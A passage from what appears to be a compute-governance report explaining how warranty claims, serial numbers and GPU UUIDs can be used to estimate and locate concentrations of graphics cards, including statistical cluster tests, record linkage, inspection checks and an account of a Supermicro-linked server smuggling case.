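Matching errors make the estimate too high. If typing mistakes or replaced serial numbers hide 100 of the 300 matches, the formula gives 6,000 cards. At a single site, the overlap is too small to use. Kestrel Analytics, the invented firm with 500 cards in Bremen, has at most 152 registrations and expects one or two claims a year. If its only claim is for an unregistered MSI card, the overlap is zero and the formula can't give an estimate. If the claim is for a registered card, the estimate is 152.

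### The comparison with tracing guns

US police have a similar problem with guns. When they recover one, ATF, the federal firearms agency, can use its serial number to trace it from the maker or importer through wholesalers and shops to the first retail buyer. If a licensed dealer later resells the gun, ATF may also identify a more recent buyer. A graphics card maker can usually trace a card only as far as a distributor.

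ATF says it identified a purchaser for 411,207 of 515,121 guns in 2023, or 79.8%. But the rate varies a great deal between cities. From 2017 to 2021, it was 88.3% for guns traced for Milwaukee and 57.9% for those traced for San Diego. At those rates, if each city had sent in 1,000 guns, the count of successful traces would be about 50% higher for Milwaukee.

Traced guns, like the cards in repair claims, would be an unrepresentative sample even if every trace succeeded. ATF warns that they are not a random sample of guns used in crime, because police can request a trace for any investigative reason and don't trace every gun. It also warns that the sources of traced guns don't necessarily represent how criminals get guns in general.

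ATF considers trace data representative of the guns used by offenders only in places where police trace guns comprehensively. Analysts can apply the same idea to graphics cards by finding a complete set of serial numbers from a source that doesn't depend on the maker. Suppose a data center closes and its liquidator lists all 200 graphics cards. If the maker's files contain registrations for 12 of them, the registration rate for that operator was 6%. A few such lists would be better evidence of registration rates in server rooms than a survey of gamers, although operators whose cards go to a liquidator may differ from those trying to hide.

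### Which biases matter most

The ranking runs from the largest likely effect to the smallest. The sizes come from the ranges and examples above, so they are rough and will differ between makers.

| Rank | Bias | Effect on the estimated number of cards | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators stay out of the records because of how they use their cards | Too low | Can hide an entire site |
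| 2 | The analyst assumes the wrong claim share | Too low if the assumed share is too high, and the reverse | Up to a factor of 6 |
| 3 | The analyst assumes the wrong failure rate | Too low if the assumed rate is too high, and the reverse | Up to a factor of 5 |
| 4 | Registered owners claim more often (capture-recapture only) | Too low | A factor of 1.5 to 2.5, or more if claims require registration |
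| 5 | Registered owners have moved | Too high at the old address, too low at the new one | About half of household addresses after three years |
| 6 | Claims include cards with no fault | Too high | Up to a factor of 1.8 |
| 7 | Errors hide matches between lists (capture-recapture only) | Too high | A factor of 1.5 if a third of matches are lost |
| 8 | Cards spend time in shops before use | Too low | About 25% for cards that shipped a year ago and spent three months in shops |
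| 9 | Recent claims are not yet in the database | Too low | Up to 25% of a year's claims |

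## Testing whether claims point to a concentration of cards

Repair returns are too incomplete for an accurate count of the cards in a country, but an analyst can still use them to check whether one place produces more claims than it should. Health departments do something similar when residents report an unusual number of cancer cases in a neighborhood. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in CDC's *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations*, defines a cancer cluster as a greater than expected number of related cases in a group of people, within an area and a period. A cluster of warranty claims fits the same definition, and much of the method carries over:

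1. Clean the records and link claims that come from the same operator.
2. Choose the unit to count by, such as an address or a district.
3. Estimate how many claims ordinary owners would produce there.
4. Calculate how surprising the actual count is.
5. Allow for the number of places tested.
6. Rule out innocent causes.

The worked example assumes a failure rate of 3% a year and a claim share of 50%, so each card produces an average of 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 claims a year. Because 50% is near the top of the plausible range, the example also includes results for a claim share of 10%.

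### Linking claims from the same operator

Claims from the same site rarely have identical details. Kestrel Analytics, the invented firm with 500 cards in Bremen, might appear in one claim as "Kestrel Analytics GmbH", in another as "KESTREL" and in a third under an employee's name. The analyst should first remove repeat returns of the same card, put names, addresses and phone numbers into one format, and convert the addresses into map coordinates.

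The standard method for linking the cleaned records dates from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter. A program compares two records field by field and treats each agreement as evidence that they match. Suppose 60% of pairs of claims from the same operator share a telephone number, compared with one in a million pairs from different operators. A shared number then multiplies the odds of a match by 600,000. A shared city might occur in 95% of true matches and 2% of other pairs, so it multiplies the odds by only about 48. The analyst can multiply these factors together if the fields are independent, but city and postcode are not.

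Two free programs, fastLink and Splink, estimate these weights from the data without examples of known matches. But *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) warns that the method treats names as different if they are in different scripts, abbreviated or in the wrong field. An operator in Almaty who writes the company's name in Cyrillic on one form and in Latin letters on the next could look like two customers.

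A million claims make about 500 billion pairs, so programs usually compare only records that already share something, such as a postcode. They then group the matching pairs, usually by the rule that if A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together, even if A and C have nothing in common. One bad link can therefore merge two large groups. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, point out that the risk of merging different people grows with the size of the population. They tested eleven ways of forming groups on three simulated datasets and on South African laboratory records, and the best reduced linkage errors by up to 66% compared with the usual rule.

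A false merge is especially harmful here because it can look like the concentration of cards the analyst is trying to find. For example, a freight forwarder's address could make 40 unrelated gamers look like one operator with 40 broken cards. Lauren and colleagues suggest removing weak links before forming groups, then merging any groups connected by a very strong link. For graphics cards, a common surname or a big retailer's name would be a weak link, and a shared invoice number would be a strong one.

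Payment details and devices can link people who give different names and addresses. In *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built a network of people who shared devices and claimed on Alibaba's insurance for the cost of returning goods, and used it to find organized groups of fraudsters. A card maker could similarly look for accounts that log in from the same computer or pay for repairs with the same bank card. This might expose an operator who has employees send in broken cards from home, though the shared computer could also belong to a repair shop.

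### Choosing the unit to count by

The best unit for counting claims is usually the street address, including any apartment or suite number, because it comes closest to a single site. Without apartment numbers, a tower block whose residents own 100 gaming cards would look the same as a server room with 100 cards, since each would produce about 1.5 claims a year at the assumed rates. Counting by linked operator is a useful second test because it can combine claims from Kestrel's head office with claims from its server room, but it depends on the links being accurate.

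District counts are easier to get, because a maker may share totals by postcode even if it won't share addresses. But the results can depend on where the boundaries are drawn. CDC's *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (2022) calls this the modifiable areal unit problem, and a common remedy is to repeat the analysis at several scales. An excess in a postcode that disappears when the analyst moves the boundary by two streets is probably an effect of where the boundary was drawn.

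A scan statistic may work better than fixed districts when an operator uses several buildings on one industrial estate. The free program SaTScan moves circles of increasing size across a map to find the one with the greatest excess of cases. It then compares that excess with the greatest excesses found in randomly simulated data, which corrects for having tried many circles. The CDC advises that the largest circle should normally contain no more than half the data or half the study area.

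The analyst should decide on the area, the period and the definition of a claim before looking at a map. An analyst who looks at the map first may draw a line around a dense patch of dots and then calculate that so many dots inside it are very unlikely.

### Setting the expected count

The CDC divides the number of cancer cases in an area by the number expected if the area had the same rates as a reference population. Because older people get more cancer, it usually calculates the expected number for each age group and adds the results. Age also matters for graphics cards, as do brand and model.

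Suppose a district has 20,000 cards under warranty. Halden, the invented board partner, finds that the annual claim rate is 1% for first-year cards, 1.5% for second-year cards and 2.5% for third-year cards. If the district has 8,000 first-year cards, 8,000 second-year cards and 4,000 third-year cards, it should produce 80 + 120 + 100 = 300 claims a year, or 0.015 per card. A district of the same size with mostly third-year cards would produce many more claims without being suspicious.

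The reference population should be similar to the district in everything except the thing under investigation. An analyst should compare a technology hub with other places where people own many expensive cards, but not with places already suspected of having server rooms. It is also better to leave the district itself out of the reference figures, because any excess there would raise the expected count.

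The number of cards in the district is often the least reliable figure in the calculation. The analyst may have to estimate it by dividing regional sales among districts according to population or the number of households with fast internet. If that estimate is 10% too low, the district will seem to have 30 extra claims.

### Calculating how surprising a count is

Statisticians use the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected count is λ, the probability of exactly *k* events is

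**P(*k*) = λ<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−λ</sup> ÷ *k*!**

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *k*. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the count typically varies from year to year, is the square root of λ.

Suppose one operator has 1,000 cards at a site in the district, and other people own another 20,000. The site should produce 15 claims a year. The other cards should produce 300, with a standard deviation of about 17, so the site adds less than the normal year-to-year variation. Without the site, chance alone would produce 315 or more claims in about one year in five. With CDC's formula, the ratio of actual to expected claims is 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.17. That interval includes 1, so nobody would notice the site from the district total.

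The same 15 claims are very unusual when counted by address. A household with one card should produce 0.015 claims a year, so its chance of making three or more in a year is about 0.015<sup>3</sup> ÷ 6, or 1 in 1.8 million. The site has a more than 99.99% chance of doing so.

Because failures can share a cause, clusters are usually less surprising than the Poisson distribution suggests. A household with one card could make three claims in a year if a faulty power supply destroyed the card and two replacements. For districts, the analyst can measure the extra variation directly. If claims in similar districts have a standard deviation of 40, rather than the 17 expected under the Poisson distribution, the test should use 40.

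### Correcting for the number of places tested

A result with a probability of 1 in 1.8 million will still occur if the analyst tests enough addresses. Among ten million households with one card each, five or six should make at least three claims in a year by chance. Households with two cards are more likely to make that many, and half a million of them would add about two more.

Five or six false alarms in ten million is still a very short list, and the true number could be lower because 3% is probably too high a failure rate for ordinary PCs. The chance of three claims rises with roughly the cube of the claim rate, so with the 0.45% that Puget Systems recorded for PNY cards, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.02.

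The analyst can choose how many claims from an address should prompt a closer look. The table shows the effect of that choice at the assumed rates of 3% and 50%.

| Claims needed in a year | False alarms among ten million one-card households | Chance of finding 75 cards | Chance of finding 200 cards | Chance of finding 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,100 | 31% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
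| 3 | 5 or 6 | 10% | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3% | 35% | Over 99.9% |

Even the strictest rule would miss very few sites with 1,000 cards, but small sites are harder to detect. Suppose a country has 20 sites with 75 cards each. With a minimum of two claims, the analyst would expect to find about six of them, along with 1,100 households that made two or more claims by chance. Unless the analyst can check 1,100 addresses cheaply, a minimum of three claims is more practical.

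Testing many districts at once also requires a correction. At the usual 5% significance level, an analyst who tests 1,000 ordinary districts should expect about 50 to look unusual. If each district normally has 300 claims, the analyst could reduce the expected false alarms to one by flagging only districts with at least about 355. A site would need around 3,700 cards to produce those 55 extra claims.

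A lead from another source removes most of this problem. If an informant names a warehouse before the analyst opens the records, the analyst has only one address to test. Even two claims from it would be good evidence of a concentration, because an address with a single card has a 1 in 9,000 chance of producing them. This works only if the informant's tip didn't come from the same records.

### The smallest site the test can find

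The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a useful size to test. Rahman puts it at 15,840 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's *RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists a peak of 209.5 trillion for the RTX 5090 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, with the results added up in 32-bit precision. The limit therefore equals 15,840 ÷ 209.5, or about 75 cards. Nvidia lists twice that speed when the card also adds up the results in 16-bit precision, which would reduce the number to 38. Training programs normally use the more precise method, so 75 is the better estimate.

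At the assumed rates, 75 cards produce about 1.1 claims a year. They have a one-in-three chance of producing none and a 10% chance of producing three or more. An analyst who relies on one year of repair returns will miss most sites of this size.

According to the CDC, researchers typically design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If detecting a site requires at least three claims in a year, the site needs about 285 cards to have that chance of being detected.

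Waiting for more claims to accumulate helps more than lowering the minimum number required. Over three years, 75 cards should produce 3.4 claims. If the analyst requires four, only one or two of the ten million households should reach that number by chance, and the probability of finding the site rises to 44%. The size needed for an 80% chance of detection falls to about 125 cards. These figures assume that the cards stay in one place and under warranty for three years, which is optimistic for an operator who replaces hardware whenever faster cards come out.

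An analyst can learn little about small sites from an absence of claims. If an address produces no claims in a year, the analyst can be fairly confident that it doesn't have many more than 200 cards, because 200 cards have only a 5% chance of producing none. If the claim share is 10%, the threshold is 1,000 cards.

### Pooling records from several companies

If an operator spreads 1,000 cards evenly over five brands, each brand can expect three claims a year instead of 15. Each has a 42% chance of getting fewer than three and missing the site. At least one of the five will almost certainly notice it, but that brand would estimate about 200 cards from three claims and might decide the site is too small to matter.

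Pooling claim records can determine whether anyone notices a smaller site. The table gives the chance that an address reaches three claims in a year, either in the pooled records or in at least one of five separate files. It assumes that every brand has the same failure rate and claim share.

| Cards at the site | Pooled, 50% claim share | Separate, 50% claim share | Pooled, 10% claim share | Separate, 10% claim share |
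|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 200 | 58% | 11% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 65% | 19% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 58% | 11% |

Pooling doesn't create extra false alarms among households with one card, because each of those households appears in only one company's file. It does make linking records harder, because the makers don't share customer numbers and the analyst has to match names and addresses that five companies collected in five different formats.

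With a claim share of 10%, each card produces only 0.003 claims a year. The site with 1,000 cards would average three claims a year, and the other 20,000 cards in the district would average 60, with a standard deviation of about 8. Seventy-five RTX 5090s would average 0.2 claims a year, with an 80% chance of producing none. If detection requires at least three claims, a site needs more than 1,400 cards to have an 80% chance of being detected within a year.

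If the claim share is 10% everywhere, the analyst can lower the threshold from three claims to two. About 45 of the ten million households would then reach the threshold by chance, and the analyst would have an 80% chance of finding the site with 1,000 cards. But households might well make claims for 50% of their failures, while the server room's operator, who has voided the warranty, makes them for only 10%. A threshold of two would then produce the 1,100 false alarms again. It is safer to estimate false alarms using the high claim share and missed sites using the low one.

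### Ruling out innocent causes

Most addresses with three or more claims will have ordinary business reasons for them. If a country has 1,000 repair shops that each send ten cards a year to a maker, nearly all of those shops will pass the test, compared with five or six households that pass it by chance.

| Cause | Why it looks like a site | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair shop | Sends in many customers' broken cards | Many models and ages; receipts in different names |
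| PC builder | Returns faulty cards in batches | New cards that failed before or soon after delivery; invoices from distributors |
| Internet café | Runs dozens of identical cards | A public business address; cards in desktop PCs; about one card per seat |
| University | One office handles returns for a whole campus | Purchases by many departments; delivery to different buildings |
| Reseller | Holds many cards for a short time | Changing serial numbers in the look-up log; the same cards later appear at other addresses |
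| Bad production lot | Produces a burst of claims in the region that received it | Serial numbers from one lot; the same fault; claims from many unrelated addresses |

A repair shop can quickly test whether claims come from one buyer by checking the mix of models. If 20 models are equally common, the chance that three unrelated customers all bring in the same one is 1 in 400, so three claims for the same model suggest that one buyer chose the cards. Receipts are better evidence, because 15 cards on one invoice are unlikely to belong to 15 different gamers.

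A PC builder can also have many cards of the same model on one invoice, so the analyst needs to check how old the cards were when they were returned. Builders catch many faults before delivery, so their returns should include many cards only a few weeks old, whereas returns from a server room should continue throughout the warranty period.

It is safer to label repair shops and computer businesses with an explanation of their claims than to delete them all from the data, because the analyst can then return to an address if other evidence points there. One of the Shenzhen repair firms, for example, used to rent out GPUs.

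### Internet cafés, universities and mines

Internet cafés, universities and cryptocurrency mines often have many cards in one place. They may be using the cards for innocent purposes, but you can rarely tell that from a repair claim.

South Korea's internet cafés, or PC bangs, compete by advertising that they have the latest GPUs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Implementing AI Training 104 Times Faster Using Idle PC Bang GPUs*. A café that replaces all its cards at once would have a large group of identical serial numbers, as a new server room would. A café with 100 RTX 5090s would also exceed 16 H100-equivalents, but it should produce only one or two warranty claims a year.

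Such a café may also rent out its cards for AI work when it has few customers. Asia Business Daily reported that the Korean company Data Alliance was testing gcube, a paid service for sharing idle GPUs in PC bangs. By 2026, gcube was pooling GPUs from sources including company servers and home gaming PCs, according to the Consumer Technology Association's *gcube* award page. Knowing that an address is a café therefore explains why it has so many cards, but doesn't show that they only run games.

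Universities need a closer look for the same reason. A hundred claims from one campus might come from a mix of students' own PCs, a design school's workstations and a research cluster. Sorting the claims by building and purchasing department should separate these sources. If 30 of the claims share a department and a delivery room, the analyst has probably found the cluster, and the university may well describe it on its website.

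Mines can have far more cards than either. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reports a study's estimate for the network behind the cryptocurrency Pearl. The two numbers in the title are probably not independent, because 320,000 cards at the RTX 3090's rated 350 watts come to exactly 112 megawatts. The estimate covers the whole network, so it doesn't show how many cards are at any one site.

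Pearl's cards perform the main calculation in AI training, matrix multiplication, but they multiply random matrices, and the study found that they did no useful AI work. A mine and a training site could therefore buy the same cards, run them equally hard and send back the same broken parts. Warranty exclusions for mining give miners a reason to say their cards were used for gaming, so the use stated on a claim form is poor evidence either way.

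### Bad production lots

A bad lot can cause a cluster of claims even where cards are not concentrated. Suppose Halden ships 300 cards from one lot to a shop in Cologne, and a faulty component causes 20% of them to fail within a year. If half of the failures lead to claims, the lot produces 30 claims instead of the usual 4.5, nearly all from Cologne. A district map would show a large excess of claims around the city, but they would come from about 30 different addresses.

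Makers have their own reasons to look for such lots. *Early Detection of Reliability Problems Using Information From Warranty Databases* (Huaiqing Wu, 2001) describes statistical rules for spotting serious faults early, with examples from car warranties. According to *Big Data and Reliability Applications* (2018), the method works from claim counts, and IBM's personal computer division used a related system to detect abrupt changes in product lifetimes. An analyst should ask the maker which lots, if any, its quality department has flagged, then use those lots' own failure rates to calculate the expected count.

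A bad lot and a real site can also occur together. If an operator buys 75 of the faulty cards, they will produce 7.5 claims in a year instead of 1.1. The address will stand out, but an analyst who divides 7.5 by the normal rate of 0.015 will estimate 500 cards. The analyst can correct the estimate by using the lot's claim rate at other addresses. If that rate is also 10%, 7.5 ÷ 0.1 gives the correct count of 75.

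## Checking that a serial number still belongs to the card

The calculations for finding a site all assume that each serial number corresponds to one card. But a maker's records track the number, which may no longer be on the hardware the maker assigned it to. A sticker can stay behind on a discarded cooler, a repair shop can move a GPU to another board, and someone who expects an inspection can copy a number. Forty serial numbers at one address are evidence of 40 particular cards only if none of this has happened.

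### The numbers an inspector can compare

A graphics card in a server has up to three identifying numbers, and the server has another. Each number stays with a different piece of hardware.

| Number | Where to find it | What it stays with | Ordinary event that separates it from the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | A sticker, often on the backplate | The part under the sticker | The owner fits a new cooler or backplate |
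| Stored serial number | Memory on the card's circuit board, readable by software on data-center GPUs | The circuit board | A repairer moves the GPU to another board |
| GPU UUID | Software reads it from the GPU | The GPU | A repairer fits a new GPU |
| Chassis serial number | A sticker on the server, and usually its management controller | The server | The owner moves the card to another server |

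The label is the weakest evidence because it is only a sticker and can even name the wrong company. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that doesn't exist, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). An inspector could still turn on such a device and use software to read the real vendor's code.

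The UUID is harder to separate from the GPU than the serial number is. Nvidia describes it as fixed and unique worldwide, so it should stay with a GPU that is moved to a new board, though it would be sensible to confirm this on a rebuilt card with a known history.

The operator could alter a server's software to report false serial numbers, so the server should be started from the inspector's own drive. Data-center GPUs from the H100 onward allow a stronger check because Nvidia builds a secret key into each one. The GPU can use this key to sign a reply, and copying a serial number doesn't copy the key.

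GeForce cards often don't report a stored serial number, so the inspector has to compare the label with the UUID. If the board partner has no table linking the two, the inspector can at least check that the model, firmware version and amount of memory fit the label. If software shows more than 32 GB on an RTX 5090, for example, someone has altered the card.

### What each mismatch suggests

| What the inspector finds | Innocent explanation | Other possibility |
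|---|---|---|
| The label and the stored number differ | New cooler or backplate | Someone moved or copied the label |
| The label is right, but the UUID belongs to another card | A repairer replaced the GPU | Someone moved the label, or built one card from the parts of two |
| The card's own numbers agree, but the maker installed it in a different server | The owner upgraded or repaired a server | Someone emptied the original server and sent the rest elsewhere |
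| Two cards report the same stored number | A mistake at the factory or repair center | Someone copied the number |
| The label is right, but software finds no GPU | A dead card, a missing driver or a loose power cable | A replica, or a card without its GPU |

Most mismatches will have an innocent explanation, at least on gaming cards. For example, an owner who converts eight cards to water cooling on one bench could easily put the wrong backplates on some of them.

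Repairs and refurbishment also cause mismatches. The maker's own repair file should explain some of them, but it won't cover work by independent workshops.

The pattern of mismatches is usually more informative than any single one. If one card in a room of 100 has the wrong label, the cause is probably a repair. If the serial numbers of all eight GPUs in each of 30 servers differ from the server maker's list, repairs can't plausibly explain it, and the inspector should ask where the original 240 GPUs went.

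### Cards rebuilt for servers

The cooler on a typical RTX 5090 is too bulky for a server that packs cards side by side, and it blows much of the hot air back into the case. A blower-style cooler is slimmer and pushes the air out of the back. Tom's Hardware shows an RTX 5090 "Turbo" with a blower-style cooler in its article on the MSI pallets. It also reports that sellers on China's underground markets regularly add memory to cards to make them better for AI.

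Some workshops move the GPU to a new circuit board that suits a server. The label stays with the old cooler, and any stored serial number stays with the old board. Only the UUID still connects the GPU to the card that left the factory, so investigators can't trace it past the workshop without a table of UUIDs.

The leftover parts can also mislead an analyst. An old board and cooler with a genuine label look like a complete card in a photograph, and someone may sell them as one. If a buyer in Warsaw enters the serial number on the maker's website to find out why the card won't start, the maker's latest record for that number will show Warsaw, even though the GPU is running in a server in China.

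Rebuilt cards are also unlikely to go back to the maker for repair, so if a site is full of them, the makers' files could contain nothing about its cards after their original shipment.

### Forty cards in one room

Suppose an operator has 40 cards from Halden, the fictional board partner, and lets an inspector read their labels and UUIDs. All 40 labels match Halden's shipping data. Halden also recorded every card's UUID at the factory, and comparing those records with the inspector's readings gives a more complicated result.

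| Cards | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Label and UUID match | Unaltered cards |
| 4 | Each UUID belongs with the label on another of the four | Mixed-up backplates |
| 2 | The UUIDs belong to cards that Halden shipped to Korea | Cards with backplates from other cards |
| 1 | The UUID is not in Halden's table | A replacement GPU from an outside workshop, or a gap in the table |

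The room contains 40 working GPUs, so the count is right. The four mixed-up cards are harmless because their labels and GPUs are all in the same room. The inspector would have noticed this sooner by comparing the full lists of labels and UUIDs before checking card by card.

The other three labels are a problem for Halden's records, because the GPUs that left the factory under those numbers are somewhere else. Halden should mark the three numbers as unreliable and search its repair file and look-up log for the missing UUIDs. The operator may be able to explain the labels easily, for example with a receipt from a dealer who sells refurbished cards.

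### Copied serial numbers in Southeast Asia

The first reports of copied serial numbers concerned servers. In late 2024, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell, which build servers around its GPUs, to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the machines they had bought. The US Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to find out how its products were reaching China, according to Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. A person close to Supermicro said smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of genuine servers onto other machines.

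Five anonymous smugglers told The Information that Supermicro's recent inspections had not caught them. Because the sources are anonymous and smugglers who are free to talk to a journalist are not a representative sample, nobody can calculate from their accounts how often the inspections failed. Supermicro responded that it follows US export rules and investigates when it learns of unlicensed exports.

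A copied serial number is on two machines, so it should eventually produce two sets of records, but the second set may never appear. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports Nvidia's statement that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Whoever has the genuine server in China then has little reason to contact the maker, and the maker's only recent record may be of the copy passing inspection.

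### The Supermicro-linked case

US prosecutors made a similar allegation on a much larger scale in March 2026, when they charged three people connected to Supermicro with conspiring to send servers to China without a license. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an unnamed Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department's figure for diverted servers is at least $510 million, which covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025, though headlines often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

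Prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number labels after the real servers had gone to China. According to EconoTimes, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports an allegation that one auditor was off-site, being entertained at the buyer's expense, and received photos and videos of the servers instead. If that is true, the people being audited supplied some of the audit evidence.

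Serial numbers don't seem to have exposed the replicas. Supermicro's compliance team grew concerned as the buyer's orders increased, and it held up shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that the defendants used false leases to make the buyer appear to have enough data-center space. The most direct evidence of the replicas is surveillance footage from the warehouse, recorded before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. The investigation had probably begun by then, because the attorney general said in December 2026 that it had lasted over a year.

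That statement accompanied a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. The new indictment adds a fourth person, Shuwei Shao, and alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, among others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) gives the current position of everyone except Ting-Wei Sun. In October, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported Sun's guilty plea.

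| Person | Role, according to prosecutors | Position on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Supermicro co-founder who directed the buyer's orders | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office who worked with Liaw | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker who helped prepare the replicas | Pleaded guilty to four counts; sentencing in September 2027 |
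| Shuwei Shao | Businessman who coordinated shipments to China | Fugitive |

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and EconoTimes reports that he is due in court on May 3, 2027. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to counts including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. His plea makes the general account more credible but doesn't establish what the others did. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, so a trial could reveal much more about how the audits went wrong.

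The case still includes the allegation about replicas, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

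### A check that a replica would fail

A non-working replica can have a perfect label, but it can't start up and report the numbers of eight GPUs. A sound check therefore needs electricity, a screen and the server maker's list of which GPUs it put in which server:

1. The inspector chooses servers at random from the maker's shipping data on the day of the visit.
2. Someone opens those boxes and connects the servers to power while the inspector watches.
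3. The inspector starts each server from a trusted drive and reads the chassis number, the stored serial numbers and the UUIDs.
4. The inspector compares these with the labels and the maker's list.
5. A short calculation on each GPU confirms that it works at about the speed of the model on the label.

The inspector should also keep the UUIDs. An operator with two warehouses could move the same working servers from one to the other between visits, and comparing the UUIDs from the two visits would reveal this.

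The inspector can start a random sample of the machines instead of all of them. If 10% of 2,107 servers were replicas, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Larger diversions are easier to find. In a separate Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. If those 74 were missing or replaced, a random sample of five would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. These figures assume that the inspector chooses the sample and looks inside each machine. An inspector who reads only the labels could check all 2,107 servers and miss every replica.

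An operator may refuse to open some of the boxes, which is informative in itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company stopped shipments to Megaspeed for this reason (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). A refusal doesn't prove that the hardware is gone, since it might belong to a customer who has forbidden access. But the inspector should count those servers as unverified and leave them out of the sample's success rate.

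### Warning signs in the records

The maker can detect some false or outdated serial numbers without a visit. It can search for most of the signs automatically and can often explain them with another record or a phone call.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Is an inspection necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people claim for the same number at the same time | A typing mistake, or a label from a scrapped card | Yes, of both cards, if photographs confirm the number |
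| A claim on a card that the maker never shipped | A late database entry, or a theft from the warehouse | Only of the card, if the factory never issued the number |
| A receipt dated before the card's manufacture | A preorder, or a typing mistake | Usually not; the dealer can confirm the sale |
| A number that belongs to a different model | A copying mistake | Only of the card, if a photograph shows the same number |
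| A claim on a card that the maker has already replaced | The maker refurbished and reissued it | Only of the card, if the repair file has no second shipment |
| A large site that never makes a claim | Spare parts and repairs on site, or hardware in storage | Yes, of the site |
| Orders that exceed the buyer's data-center space | A new building | Yes, of the site, if the landlord can't confirm the lease |

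A serial number that appears in two places matters only if the dates conflict, because cards change hands. If one owner's card is on a repair bench in Lisbon while another owner reports a fault in Seoul on a card with the same serial number, the number is either a real duplicate or a mistake. The technician in Lisbon can read one card's UUID, and the owner in Seoul can read the other's with a free program if the card still starts. Different UUIDs would show that there are two cards, and the maker's table may show which one has the wrong serial number.

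At a very large site, an absence of warranty claims may be the most useful sign that the GPUs are replicas, because replicas don't break. If all 2,107 servers in the August 2025 count had each contained eight working GPUs, the buyer would have had 16,856. If 1% of those failed each year and only 10% of failures led to a claim, there would be about 17 claims a year. If the GPUs fail independently, the chance of no claims in six months is about 1 in 4,600.

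This test applies only to a buyer who says the servers are running, since GPUs in sealed boxes don't wear out either. It also can't distinguish a warehouse of replicas from a well-run site that does its own repairs, so someone has to visit and turn the servers on to tell which it is.

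## Obtaining the records and confirming a location

An inspector can compare a site's serial numbers with a maker's list only if the maker provides the list and somebody lets the inspector into the site. Most analysts start with neither the list nor access. The maker's own investigators can search its files immediately, and a government can demand some of those files, but an outside researcher usually has to ask for them.

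### Asking the maker

Small requests are the most likely to succeed. A maker reveals little about its business by confirming which market twelve serial numbers came from, and it may welcome the numbers as evidence that cards are leaking from its sales channels. MSI volunteered this kind of finding when it traced RTX 5090 cards in China to overseas retail markets, but it released none of the data.

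Makers have good commercial reasons to keep the full files secret. Shipping data show how many cards each distributor takes. A rival could use the data to poach the best distributors, and distributors could use it to bargain for better terms. Published serial-number ranges would also help counterfeiters print plausible labels, and a maker that pools customer files with its competitors may face antitrust scrutiny.

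A maker may also worry about what a search would find. If it found illegally exported cards, it would have to refuse to repair them, and its distributors could face prosecution. Its lawyers may advise against an open-ended search, although ignoring obvious signs of illegal export is no defense. An analyst will probably do better by submitting a list of specific serial numbers, or by letting the maker run the search and release only the counts.

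Makers of scarce products can demand information by contract. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia requires neoclouds, companies that buy GPUs and rent them out, to provide customer lists before it allocates any chips. Nvidia hasn't published such a requirement. A board partner that sells gaming cards through thousands of shops has no such leverage over the buyers.

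### What US export rules make companies keep

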